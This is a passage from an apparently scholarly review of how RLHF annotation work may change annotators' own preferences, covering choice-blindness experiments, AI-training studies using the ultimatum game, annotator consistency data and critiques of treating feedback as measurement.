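Later experiments avoided the problem. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 such studies with 2,191 participants. It found that choosing still changed preferences, by an average of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), and found no evidence that selective publication explained the result. The effect is about as large as a typical one in social psychology. Brehm therefore seems to have been right that choosing changes preferences, even though his design couldn't show it.

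In some improved experiments, people make a choice without knowing what they are choosing. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) describes a study in which participants chose between two holiday destinations that supposedly flashed on a screen too briefly to see. The screen had shown only nonsense symbols, so the choice couldn't reveal an existing preference. Participants still rated their "chosen" destination higher afterwards, and a follow-up found some of these changes up to three years later. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* reports the same pattern for faces. In both experiments, ratings of the rejected option stayed about the same.

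Since these choices were arbitrary, believing that one has chosen something seems enough to make one value it more. But an annotator rarely sees the same reply twice, so her choices could affect later ones only if the change in value extended to features that many replies share, such as length.

### How quickly the shifts fade

Decisions can change how people value features, at least briefly. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) asked 28 students to imagine looking for work and to rate features of possible jobs from −5 to +5. The students then chose between two offers. One had an 18-minute commute and a private office. The other had a 35-minute commute and a cubicle, but paid $1,400 more and came with better holidays. They rated the features again right after choosing and a week later.

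In a second experiment, 82 students made the same choice, then chose between two other jobs, and repeated the ratings after only 10 to 15 minutes. The table shows how much the average feature rating favoured the job the student chose.

| | Before the offers | At the decision | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.10 after a week |
| Second experiment, same jobs | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.90 within about 15 minutes |
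| Second experiment, other jobs | 0.84 | 1.56 | 1.01 after 10 minutes |

The students had leaned towards their chosen job from the start, and making the decision roughly doubled that leaning. For example, a student who took the better-paid job might become less bothered by the long commute. The shift had disappeared a week later.

Simon and colleagues also conclude that the shifts faded within 15 minutes in three of the four groups of choosers in the second experiment. The exception was the group that chose the higher salary, which contained 63% of the students, so the average for that pair of jobs hardly fell. The evidence for fading within a week is therefore clearer, though it comes from only 28 people.

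The students also rated how much weight each feature deserved, from 0 to 8. Before the decision, they gave equal weight to what turned out to be the advantages and the drawbacks of their chosen job. At the decision, they rated the advantages 1.33 points higher. After a week the difference was 0.41, so most of this shift had faded too.

Some of the apparent fading may come from changes in the wording of the questions. When they made their decision, the students rated a cubicle "at Bonnie's Best", one of the two employers, but before and afterwards they rated a cubicle in general. Simon and colleagues doubt that the wording could explain why so many features moved in the predicted direction.

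These results support the separation claim, because the old preferences returned without anyone trying to restore them. But the students had finished with the decision, because the researchers had told them that both companies had moved out of state and asked them to think about other jobs. Simon and colleagues expect shifts to last longer when people keep returning to a decision, as when a driver regrets her choice of car every time she buys petrol. An annotator doesn't return to the same pair of replies, but she may have to weigh length against warmth again a minute later, before the last shift has faded.

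### Reasons for a choice nobody made

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues at Lund University in Sweden used a card trick to separate what people chose from what they believed they had chosen. They showed participants two photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. On some trials, the experimenter instead handed them a card with the other face, which had been hidden behind the chosen one.

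Most participants accepted the wrong photograph and explained why they had preferred it. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) calls this effect *choice blindness* and reports that participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, by another group, found that people missed more of the swaps when the faces looked sad.

Johansson and colleagues later tested whether people come to prefer the face they wrongly believe they chose. Forty participants each judged 15 pairs of faces, with swaps in three of them, and then judged the same pairs again without swaps. They chose the same face as before in 93% of the comparison pairs but 57% of the swapped pairs. Finally, they rated each face separately on a 10-point scale. They rated the face they had originally chosen 1.2 points higher than the other face in the comparison pairs, and 0.2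 points higher in the swapped pairs.

Chen and Risen's objection doesn't apply to these figures, because the researchers decided at random which choices to swap. The effect looks even larger when participants didn't detect the swap: they repeated only 44% of those original choices. That figure is harder to interpret, since people with a weak preference are probably less likely to notice a swap and more likely to change their minds anyway.

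Participants also looked longer at the rejected face when they received it through the trick, and people often come to like what they see more of. To check this, the researchers openly gave 20 other people the rejected photograph to look at for ten seconds. They repeated 78% of their choices, compared with 62% in a matching group that received the photograph through the trick. So longer viewing may explain part of the effect, but probably not all of it.

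The preference for the wrong face may not last. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) had 32 people choose between faces and later rate each one. On the same day, chosen faces were rated higher than rejected ones by 0.68 standard deviations if participants had only chosen, 0.91 if they had also explained a real choice, and 0.38 if they had explained a swapped one. When 25 of them rated the faces again about two weeks later, the gaps were 0.54, 0.58 and 0.55 respectively. Explaining a real choice had strengthened the preference and explaining a swapped one had weakened it, but neither effect was still visible.

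### Political opinions a week later

Opinions about faces may be easy to change and forget. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tried the same kind of deception with Swedish political issues, such as whether the state should take over schools from local councils. In two experiments, 140 and 232 participants marked on a tablet how much they agreed with 12 statements. An experimenter then went through four of the answers with them, after the software had moved two of the four to the opposite side of the scale.

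One group only read each answer aloud and confirmed it, while the other also explained it. Participants could press a button to change any answer, and they corrected about half of the false ones. Minutes later, they answered a paper survey on many of the same issues, and they answered another about a week after that. The table shows how far their opinions had moved towards the false answers they accepted, on a 100-point scale. The figures combine both experiments.

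| | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed the false answer | About 20 points | About 10 points |
| Confirmed and explained it | About 30 points | About 20 points |

A week later, between 41% and 47% of these opinions were still on the opposite side of the scale from where they had started. Among answers the software had not changed, only 12% to 17% had switched sides.

People chose which false answers to accept, so the table doesn't compare randomly assigned groups. A fairer comparison includes every false answer, corrected or not. A week later, opinions on issues with a false answer had moved about 5 points further in the first experiment, and 7 points further in the second, than on issues where the software hadn't changed the answer. If the false answers that people corrected had no effect, the accepted half must have moved opinions by roughly 9 and 15 points. These figures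 are close to those in the table, so selection probably doesn't explain most of the effect.

The benefit of not having to give reasons is less certain. When the researchers counted every false answer, asking for an explanation made no significant difference to how far opinions moved. People who had to explain their answers corrected somewhat more of the false ones, so the false answers they accepted may have concerned weaker opinions. Longer explanations of accepted answers didn't produce larger shifts. The results fit the idea that defending a position changes people more than going along with it, but they are not strong evidence for it.

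It is also unclear whether these people had acquired a new value or a false belief about themselves. Strandberg and colleagues favour a version of self-perception theory, in which people treat the answer on the screen as evidence of what they think. Someone who believes she supported state-run schools last week has some reason to say so again. One could test this by telling her what she had really answered and asking again, but the researchers took their last ratings before revealing the trick.

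### Swapped chatbot replies

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested choice blindness in the kind of task annotators do. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies from a public dataset that Anthropic collected for RLHF. Half of the comparisons were each followed by a page that showed one reply under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. On four of these pages, the reply was the one the participant had rejected.

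Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people reported none. One participant had chosen a reply explaining why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. The next page instead showed a reply that described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

But most of the undetected cases were less clear than that. Language models sorted the justifications into four categories, and Wu reports manual checks of the results.

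| Justification | Swapped trials |
|---|---|
| Said that this was not the chosen reply | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the reply originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the swapped reply | 21% |
| Gave only general praise, such as "Good response" | 35.5% |

Only about a fifth of the justifications clearly adopted the swapped reply, while over a third still fitted the original choice. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* found a similar pattern among 100 people making financial decisions. When they missed a swap, 20% of their responses implied a changed preference and 62% fitted the original one. Failing to report a swap therefore doesn't mean that someone has accepted the other option.

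Wu also tested fifteen language models as possible replacements for human judges. When told that they had picked the other reply, nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time. But some relied on their own written reasons, which were still in the conversation. Without those reasons, one model's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%.

In a third experiment, Wu trained reward models on the dataset after reversing some of its labels at random. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the preferred reply's average lead in score for a small model, and the same drop took 33% for a larger one. But with 10% reversed, the small model's accuracy at ranking pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. This fits the usual preference model, in which random mistakes make annotators look less consistent without changing which reply usually wins. Reversing 30% of labels did far more damage when Wu reversed the closest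 pairs instead of random ones. With half of all labels reversed, using the reward model to pick the best of up to 64 replies worked no better than picking at random, even though the scores it gave the chosen replies kept rising.

This third experiment shows what effect wrong labels would have, but not how many of them annotators produce. Wu's participants saw the swapped reply only after choosing, and ordinary annotation software doesn't swap replies. The 91% figure suggests that annotators would seldom catch such an error, but it doesn't mean that 91% of labels are unreliable.

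Wu writes that choice blindness "does not merely hide preferences; it *changes* them", but the experiment with annotators did not measure this, because the participants never judged the swapped pairs again. Wu lists repeated testing as future work. The claim rests on earlier studies, the one in which people chose between the same faces again and one in which false answers shifted voting intentions. It may well be true of chatbot replies too, but testing it would require asking annotators to compare the same pairs a second time.

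### Inattention, politeness and weak preferences

Some of Wu's participants may not have read the second page. A person who wanted to finish quickly could write a justification from memory, which would then fit the reply she originally chose. Wu attributes such justifications to implicit memory, but the experiment can't distinguish implicit memory from inattention. Inattention is a less likely explanation for Strandberg's results, because participants had to read each statement aloud and say where their answer was on the scale. Inattention also can't explain why people later preferred the swapped faces, since a face they hadn't looked at should have no effect on their later preferences.

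A more serious possibility is that people notice the swap but are too polite to say so. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had people choose between photographs and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. In two experiments with 64 people in total, pupils widened after swaps whether or not the participant said anything. The researchers conclude that people often notice a swap and keep quiet. A participant might think she pressed the wrong key, or hesitate to accuse the experimenter of a mistake.

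Johansson and colleagues cite an earlier eye-tracking study from their own laboratory that found the opposite, that pupils widened only when people reported the swap. Some of Grassi and colleagues' comparisons involve very few people, and a pupil can widen without the person knowing why. But other evidence also suggests that people often notice a swap without saying so. Taya and colleagues' participants pointed out only 17% of swaps as they happened, but by the end three quarters of the participants had mentioned a problem, at least when asked. Nine of Wu's participants reported no swaps during the task but described the swapping in a final questionnaire.

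If people notice swaps and keep quiet, choice blindness is weaker evidence of how well they know their own minds. But politeness explains the later shifts less easily. Johansson and colleagues found that 83% of people who reported a swap repeated their original choice. Those who said nothing could have played along in the second round too. It is harder to believe that many of Strandberg's participants kept pretending on a paper survey a week later, when they had been free all along to press a button and correct the answer.

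Weak preferences probably explain much of the blindness. In Strandberg's second experiment, people's average confidence was 77 out of 100 for the false answers they corrected and 58 for those they accepted. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, where chance would give 50%, so many of the pairs must have been hard to tell apart. Still, people did have preferences. Those who judged faces repeated 93% of their choices when nobody interfered, but a swap was enough to reverse many of them.

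This is reassuring about an annotator's firmest values, which she is likely to defend if somebody misreports them, but less so about the close comparisons that make up much of her work. If she has no clear preference between a short reply and a warm one, believing that she chose the short one may give her a reason to choose it again.

Real annotators seldom receive false reports of their choices, but those who follow a company's rule make many choices that don't reflect their own preferences. As long as an annotator remembers that she picked the short reply because the guidelines required it, she has no reason to conclude that she likes short replies. She may lose track of this if the company trains her to favour short replies and then asks "Which do you prefer?" several hundred times a day. That wording encourages her to treat the company's choice as her own, whereas "Which fits the guidelines?"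 would remind her that she is applying a rule. Nobody seems to have tested whether the second wording protects annotators' preferences, but a company could easily switch to it.

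## What annotators carry away from training an AI

Few of the people in the experiments so far thought they were teaching a machine. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, told some of their participants that they were training an AI, and found that this alone changed their answers. In later experiments they invited people back, told them the training was over, and checked whether the old answers returned.

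### Turning down money to teach a machine

They used the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts the split or refuses it, leaving both with nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often refuse offers of less than about 30% of the total.

In the first experiment, 213 people recruited online played 24 rounds, always as the player who accepts or refuses an offer. The offers ranged from $1 to $6 out of $10, half of them supposedly from an AI and half from other participants. The researchers told 110 people that their answers would train an AI, which they would meet in a second session. This group also saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI". The other 103 knew about the second session but heard nothing about training.

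The people training an AI rejected significantly more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3) than the control group did (p = 0.01). The two groups responded similarly to fair offers.

Refusing offers cost participants little. Their bonus was 5% of what they had earned in one randomly drawn round, so turning down $3 could cost them at most 15 cents. If all six offers came up equally often, someone who refused every unfair one lost about 5 cents on average, compared with basic pay of about 85 cents for six minutes' work. Participants also had a selfish reason to refuse, because the bonus would rise to 15% in the second session, when an AI that had learned to make better offers would be worth more to them.

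The second experiment therefore added a group who learned that only other participants would face the AI they trained. The table shows how many more unfair offers each training group refused than its control group, in standard deviations estimated from the reported test results. A typical effect is about 0.4.

| Who would face the AI | People training it | Controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
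| The participant (first experiment) | 110 | 103 | 0.36 |
| The participant (second experiment) | 127 | 101 | 0.62 |
| Only other people (second experiment) | 107 | 101 | 0.69 |

People refused as much on behalf of strangers as for themselves. According to TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, the results were also similar when nobody in the study would face the AI. This counts slightly against the idea that people gave up money to protect others, though they may have imagined that somebody would use the AI elsewhere.

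*Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) had found something different. Its participants also trained an algorithm that would affect a later group's earnings, but they behaved more generously only when the algorithm might harm them too.

A participant who is told that an AI is learning may simply start asking herself "Should an AI get away with offering $2?" instead of "Would I take $2?" She can answer the new question without changing her mind about the old one. If so, she should go back to taking the $2 once the AI has stopped learning.

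### After the training ended

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the same game. After the first session, the researchers invited participants to play again and told them their answers would no longer train an AI. People who had trained one before were still more likely to refuse unfair offers. The researchers conclude that the new behaviour had become habitual.

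This was a return test, and people did not fully go back to their old answers. The result is evidence against mere compliance. It also suggests that designers can't safely promise that an annotator's uninstructed choices will be the same after the training as before. Whether it is evidence against the separation claim depends on why people kept refusing.

If the participants had formed a habit, their values may not have changed. A participant might see the familiar screen and press the "reject" key before she has compared $2 with nothing. But if the sessions were like those in 2023, she had unlimited time to consider each offer and saw only about a dozen unfair ones in six minutes, which is very little practice for forming a habit in the strict sense.

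Alternatively, the first session may have reminded people of a standard they already held. Many people think a $9–$1 split is unfair, but they may not think about fairness during a low-paid online study. The mention of an AI could bring the standard to mind, as could the webcam, by making them feel watched. Playing the same game again could then remind them of it. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, the university's account of the research, reports Kool's similar suggestion that the experiment may have brought out people's natural tendency to refuse unfair offers. The researchers had not asked participants about their motives.

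A later paper from the same group, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), fits this explanation fairly well. Participants trained an AI to *respond* to proposals that they or others would make in a later session. An AI that had learned to accept $1 would let the proposer keep $9. A participant who expected to play against it therefore had two selfish reasons to accept low offers: she would get the money now and have an easier opponent later. Participants refused unfair offers anyway, and the researchers infer that they relied more on intuition than on deliberation. The refusals make a selfish strategy unlikely, but someone could also refuse after careful thought, because she doesn't want to teach a machine to tolerate greed.

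Some participants may really have come to care more about equal shares. Nobody had told them to refuse, and they had given up money to do it, so self-perception theory predicts they would conclude that fairness matters to them. A few minutes seems short for a lasting change in values, though a single false survey answer shifted some people's political opinions for a week.

A second session could distinguish between these explanations if the researchers changed more than the instructions. The "gap" in the table is the difference between people who trained an AI and people who didn't.

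| Change to the second session | Habit | Reminder of an old standard | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone first reads that many people refuse low offers | Gap remains | Gap closes | Gap remains |
| New keys and a new screen layout | Gap shrinks | Gap remains | Gap remains |
| Participants split $10 with someone who can't refuse | No gap | Trainers give more | Trainers give more |

Including offers that favour the participant would also help, because someone who has only got used to rejecting stingy offers should happily take $9 out of $10, while someone who has come to value equality might turn it down. Treiman and colleagues' 2023 experiments could not reveal this difference, because no offer gave the participant more than $6. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught* tested whether people pick up a dislike of inequality from others, using a version of the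 ultimatum game with offers ranging from 10% to 90% of the money. Participants played before and after a learning phase, and were told of a different proposer each time so that a grudge against one proposer couldn't explain their answers.

### How often annotators contradict themselves anyway

Treiman and colleagues used control groups, but studies of working annotators often don't. Without a control group, we can't interpret a change in an annotator's labels unless we know how much labels change when nobody has tried to change them.

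In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers label 50 items in each of four language tasks, such as judging whether a text was offensive, and label them again two weeks later. The 16 people who finished both rounds gave the same label 74.2% of the time. Even the most consistent person repeated only 81.5% of their labels, so a few careless workers can't explain the result. But the researchers had picked items on which earlier annotators disagreed, so labels for ordinary items are probably more stable.

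An earlier experiment on hate speech produced a similar figure, 74.5%. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) concludes from this that labels are much less stable than the people who collect them usually assume.

So an annotator who changes a quarter of her answers may not have changed her preferences at all. The direction of the changes is more informative. Suppose she compares 50 pairs of replies, each with one long and one short, before and after a month of work, and changes her answer on 13 of them. If she is only wavering, she should switch from long to short about as often as from short to long, even if she usually prefers short replies. A split of 7 to 6 wouldn't suggest a shift. A split of 11 to 2 or more, in either direction, would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, so it would be good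 evidence of a shift, whatever the cause.

Comparing annotators with one another helps too. Wavering makes people disagree with each other, but a shared influence can move them all the same way, so that they agree with each other but not with their own earlier answers. Abercrombie and colleagues list two possible reasons for this pattern, systematic errors and "value changes", which they say something like the #MeToo movement might cause. A new company guideline could also produce the pattern without changing anyone's values.

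A shift shared by all annotators matters more to an AI company than individual wavering. If each of 1,000 annotators wavers independently, most of the wavering cancels out. But if a stressful month makes all of them 5 percentage points more likely to pick the more soothing reply, the average moves by 5 points, and hiring more annotators under the same conditions won't help. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stress and distress could affect annotators in this way. They describe how to test this but have no data yet.

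Ratings waver as well as labels. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average rating rose by 0.44 points, which was not statistically significant. But individual ratings moved a good deal. The standard error of a single rating was 1.585 points, and a comparison of two ratings includes the error in both, so one person's rating has to change by more than

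1.96 × √2 × 1.585 ≈ 4.4 points

before one can be 95% confident that the change is more than wavering. Someone who gave the idea a 4 and later an 8 would fall short of that.

The repeated idea also prevented a misleading conclusion about AI. Between the two rounds, Zhang and colleagues had tuned an AI system to choose ideas that the researchers would like. Its second set of ideas scored 0.29 points higher than its first, but the repeated idea gained 0.44, so the higher score doesn't show that tuning improved the system.

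Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much weight the researchers gave to eight qualities, including originality and clarity, by checking how well each one predicted the overall rating. They detected no significant change in these weights, and conclude that people's priorities stayed the same while their use of the scale shifted. This fits the separation claim, but a study of 63 people could miss a modest change in the weights, and nobody had trained these researchers to judge by a new rule.

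### A month of labelling manipulation

In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues studied people before and after real annotation work. Their 25 annotators were psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and adolescents, five of each. Over about four weeks, they labelled 1,021 AI-generated dialogues in which somebody tries to influence a teenager. For each dialogue, they chose from 20 influence techniques, such as flattery, and described the speaker's intentions, the teenager's reaction and the possible consequences.

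Each person labelled 30 dialogues in the first week, about 175 more over the next two weeks, and then the original 30 again. The repeated sets covered 150 dialogues in total. The researchers wanted to know whether any changes came from greater competence, random noise or a "varying worldview".

The changes in annotators are mostly attributed to greater competence. They took 5.9 minutes per dialogue, down from 6.6, and reported more confidence in their answers. Their descriptions became more detailed and more often mentioned effects on people other than the teenager. The psychologists and communication experts listed an average of 3.27 consequences per dialogue, up from 2.28, while the other groups listed hardly any more than before.

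The technique labels are harder to interpret. Annotators kept 65% of them on average, compared with 74% in Abercrombie and colleagues' study, but choosing several labels from a list of 20 gives people more chances to be inconsistent than choosing one from two or three. Some of the changes were systematic. Annotators used "labeling" (telling people what sort of person they are) 46% more often in the second round and "liking" 25% less often, often replacing "liking" with "labeling". Random changes would have left these totals about the same.

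The annotators' agreement with each other rose only from 0.319 to 0.327 by the end of the work, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and the change was not significant. It should have risen more if the work had given everyone a common outlook. The experts' agreement rose slightly more, from 0.383 to 0.405, and the non-experts' did not rise at all.

Markiewicz and colleagues also gave the labels to language models as examples and tested how well the models labeled other dialogues. With 30 examples, the models scored 0.521 using the early labels and 0.536 using the late ones. The researchers take this as a sign that the late labels were better. But they scored the models against labels the same annotators had produced in the middle two weeks, and they had held a session to answer the annotators' questions just after the first 30 dialogues. The late labels may therefore have worked better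 because the annotators had settled into a consistent way of using the list, whether or not it was more accurate.

The evidence about annotators' worldview comes mainly from their own accounts. In interviews with five of them, some said they noticed manipulation in everyday conversation without looking for it, and some had discussed the techniques with their children or friends. So the work affected them outside the job. The simplest explanation is that they had always disliked manipulation and had learned to recognise more of it.

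Some changes are harder to explain that way. Annotators also reported seeing irony as manipulation and looking for hidden intentions in remarks that had once seemed neutral. They may have become better at detecting manipulation, or begun to object to things they once considered harmless. The study had no group that labelled the first and last sets without doing the work in between, so it can't show how much of any change came from the work. Even with such a group, the researchers would have needed to ask how bad each kind of influence was, not only which kind it was.

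### Asking annotators where they stand

An annotator might also change her mind because the task makes her examine her own standards. *Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of task, called *reflexive annotating*, with 30 crowd workers. The workers first described their ethnicity, gender and abilities, and how these had helped or hindered them in life. They then rated the fairness of a job advertisement and a beauty advertisement. Finally, they reread both, highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, and explained how their own background had shaped each judgment. The task took about half an hour.

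One woman rated the job advertisement "very fair", but when she reread it, she noticed that it asked for native English speakers. She wrote that this could exclude people who had learned English later but spoke it perfectly. Other workers became more aware of what they might be missing, and one admitted to overlooking the needs of disabled people.

The woman's opinion of the advertisement clearly changed, but her idea of fairness may not have. She probably already thought that employers shouldn't turn away qualified people for no good reason, and just hadn't noticed that this employer might. If her value is what she endorses on reflection, the task may even have brought her answer closer to it, but if it is her ranking of particular advertisements, the task changed it.

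The task may also have pushed her towards finding fault. The researchers had filled both texts with cues about fairness and asked the workers to search for them, much as the students who wrote about tuition fees had to search for arguments. No comparison group reread the advertisements without the questions about identity, so a second reading alone might have changed her judgement. The study also doesn't show whether she would judge another advertisement differently a week later.

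Some workers found the questions upsetting. One man became emotional remembering the pressure to fit in as a child, and a woman felt guilty about the advantages she had as a white person. Others wrote as little as possible, including one whose whole explanation was "Women". Arzberger and colleagues interpret such answers to mean that the workers understood the task but chose to hold back. The workers whose views shifted were willing to engage with the questions, so requiring this kind of reflection from every annotator might change fewer minds than the study suggests.

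## What a feedback pipeline can claim to measure

When a company describes collecting annotators' judgments as measurement, it is claiming that the labels record preferences the annotators already had, that instructions and training only standardise how they report those preferences, and that taking part doesn't change their values.

Researchers usually assume, without saying so, that the preferences existed beforehand. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call it a "strong assumption" that the interface either doesn't matter or is good enough to bring out "stable ground-truth preferences". They explicitly make the claim about standardising, saying that their training changes how people use a reward function and not the function itself. Researchers also rarely state the claim that taking part changes nobody's values. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and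 Influenceable Reward Functions* that current methods represent a person's preferences by a single reward function that never changes. A company also treats an annotator's preferences as fixed when it pools her labels from her first week and her fiftieth.

These claims can fail separately. An annotator's early labels may accurately reflect her preferences even if a year of labelling then changes those preferences. But if she had no preferences about chatbot replies before the training, the training had nothing to standardise.

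### Was there a preference to record?

According to Ghafouri and colleagues, most RLHF projects take for granted that each annotator has a preference about the replies, that the task captures it, and that combining the answers of people who disagree recovers the truth. Other researchers had already criticised the third assumption, so Ghafouri and colleagues concentrate on the first two.

They accept that the model is reasonable when annotators share an understanding of what they are judging, have stable views about it, and fill in a form that doesn't distort those views. Choosing between a correct answer and an obviously wrong one probably meets all three conditions, but judging whether a chatbot was right to stay neutral about a controversial celebrity may meet none.

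The most troubling possibility, in the earlier notation, is that v is missing. The annotator still has to enter a number, so she produces a y from the question, her mood and whatever she notices. Survey researchers call this a *non-attitude*. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish it from three other kinds of response and illustrate them with PRISM, a public collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies. In each example, one person rated the same reply more than once on a 100-point scale.

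| Kind of response | What the person rated | Scores | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" | 10, 50, 100 | Leave out or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact, such as a careless reading | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47, 1 | Fix the form or screen the annotators |
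| Genuine preference, not yet settled | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 | Use for training |

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical reply differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine preference. They looked only at cases where the scores conflicted, so this doesn't mean that most annotations are non-attitudes. They also classified each case partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content, so it is unsurprising that they classified every conflicting score for a greeting or a thank-you as a non-attitude.

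How often people contradict themselves is less clear. In the paper's main analysis of PRISM, 20% of the pairs of ratings that should have matched were at least 15 points apart. In an appendix that uses the same threshold but includes far more pairs, the figure is 55%.

A second dataset, PluriHarms, shows where the conflicts arise. A hundred people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. On three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring the alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to increase the reactor's output by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

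Those two requests may not be equivalent. Their average ratings were 80 and 65, so the group thought the first was worse, perhaps because "ignoring alarms" sounds more reckless. But when both requests were plainly harmless, as with two questions about where Goldman Sachs executives studied, 89% of people rated them within 15 points of each other. People seem to be much more consistent when the answer is obvious.

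Ghafouri and colleagues then examined what happens when a company leaves out its least consistent annotators. They sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, compared with a baseline for that person. The more consistent half rated requests 13 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. Leaving out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

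Removing inconsistent annotators can reverse a majority label. Suppose 6 of 10 consistent annotators call a request harmful, but only 3 of 10 inconsistent ones do. The full group of 20 votes 11 to 9 that the request is harmless, while the consistent annotators alone vote 6 to 4 that it is harmful. The reversal shows that the two groups disagree, but not which is right.

This is harder to settle because the researchers measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied across different requests on the same theme. Someone who sees no harm in a question about the dangers of self-injury but is appalled by a request for methods will give widely varying ratings, although her view is clear and sensible. Someone who objects to any mention of the subject will look more consistent. A company that keeps only consistent annotators might therefore be selecting people who apply blunt rules, and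 training annotators to be more consistent might have the same effect.

The 18.6% figure is good evidence that a company's verdicts can depend heavily on which annotators it keeps, but much weaker evidence that the remaining annotators' ratings are closer to anyone's values. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering leads to better reward models. They found that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, so carelessness can't explain all of it. Demographics, politics and psychological traits hardly predicted it, so a company can't avoid the problem by recruiting different kinds of people.

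A textbook chapter published by Manning acknowledges that people routinely violate the assumption that preferences are stable, but argues that RLHF is still useful because it mostly deals with style and performance. That seems right, but people enjoying a chatbot is not evidence that its annotators already held the preferences they expressed when asked.

*Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) argues that RLHF resembles both survey research, because companies collect and combine people's judgments, and content moderation, because those judgments determine what a system may say. An instruction that is proper in moderation can ruin a survey. A company has to tell its moderators what counts as harmful, but a poll would be worthless if the pollster told people what good government looks like before asking whether they were getting it.

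D'Alonzo and colleagues read OpenAI's public reports and product documents from 2017 onwards. They conclude that current RLHF falls short of the standards survey researchers expect, for instance on whether the questions measure what they are supposed to and which population the raters represent. They add that raters learn in advance how to interpret "good" behaviour, and that companies then filter out disagreements or merge them into one answer. This leaves a narrow view of good behaviour, and OpenAI's public documents disclose too little for outsiders to examine how the company arrived at it.

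Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite this argument and agree that judgments in RLHF are more like survey answers than observations of stable preferences. That view is somewhat at odds with their promise not to change the annotator's reward function.

### Why a good fit proves little

Suppose, though, that an annotator slightly favours the longer and warmer of two replies. Before any training she picks it 73% of the time, which the usual formula converts to a lead of 1 point. The company then trains her to judge replies by length, after which she picks the shorter one 95% of the time.

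The formula now predicts her answers much better. A common measure of how badly a formula predicts is *cross-entropy*, which is 0 for perfect prediction and about 0.69 for tossing a coin. Hers falls from

−(0.73 ln 0.73 + 0.27 ln 0.27) ≈ 0.58

to

−(0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05) ≈ 0.20

But the program's estimate also puts the short reply ahead by ln(0.95 / 0.05), or about 2.9 points, although she had it 1 point behind before the training. If the training didn't change her preference, the estimate ranks the replies backwards, so the company can't claim both that it left her values untouched and that it has measured them.

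Designers can train people without teaching them to share the designers' tastes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught a rule for combining payoffs, and an annotator could apply such a rule to her own payoffs. Her trained answers may then report her values better than her earlier ones did. But the formula's fit to her answers improves in this case too. If designers train people to follow a formula and then point to how well it predicts their answers, their argument is circular.

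Other common signs of quality, such as agreement between annotators and repeatable answers, have the same weakness. Slides for a short course from AAPOR (2026), an association of survey researchers, distinguish two easily confused questions, whether a label is correct and whether it reflects the concept the designers had in mind.

Rewarding agreement makes the measurement more circular. An example outside RLHF is Community Notes, the system on the social network X in which users judge notes attached to misleading posts. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how X in September 2022 tied users' eligibility to participate to how well they agree with the eventual outcome. This gives users who want to stay eligible a reason to predict the outcome instead of judging the note. Agreement could then rise because judgments improved or because users got better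 at guessing the outcome.

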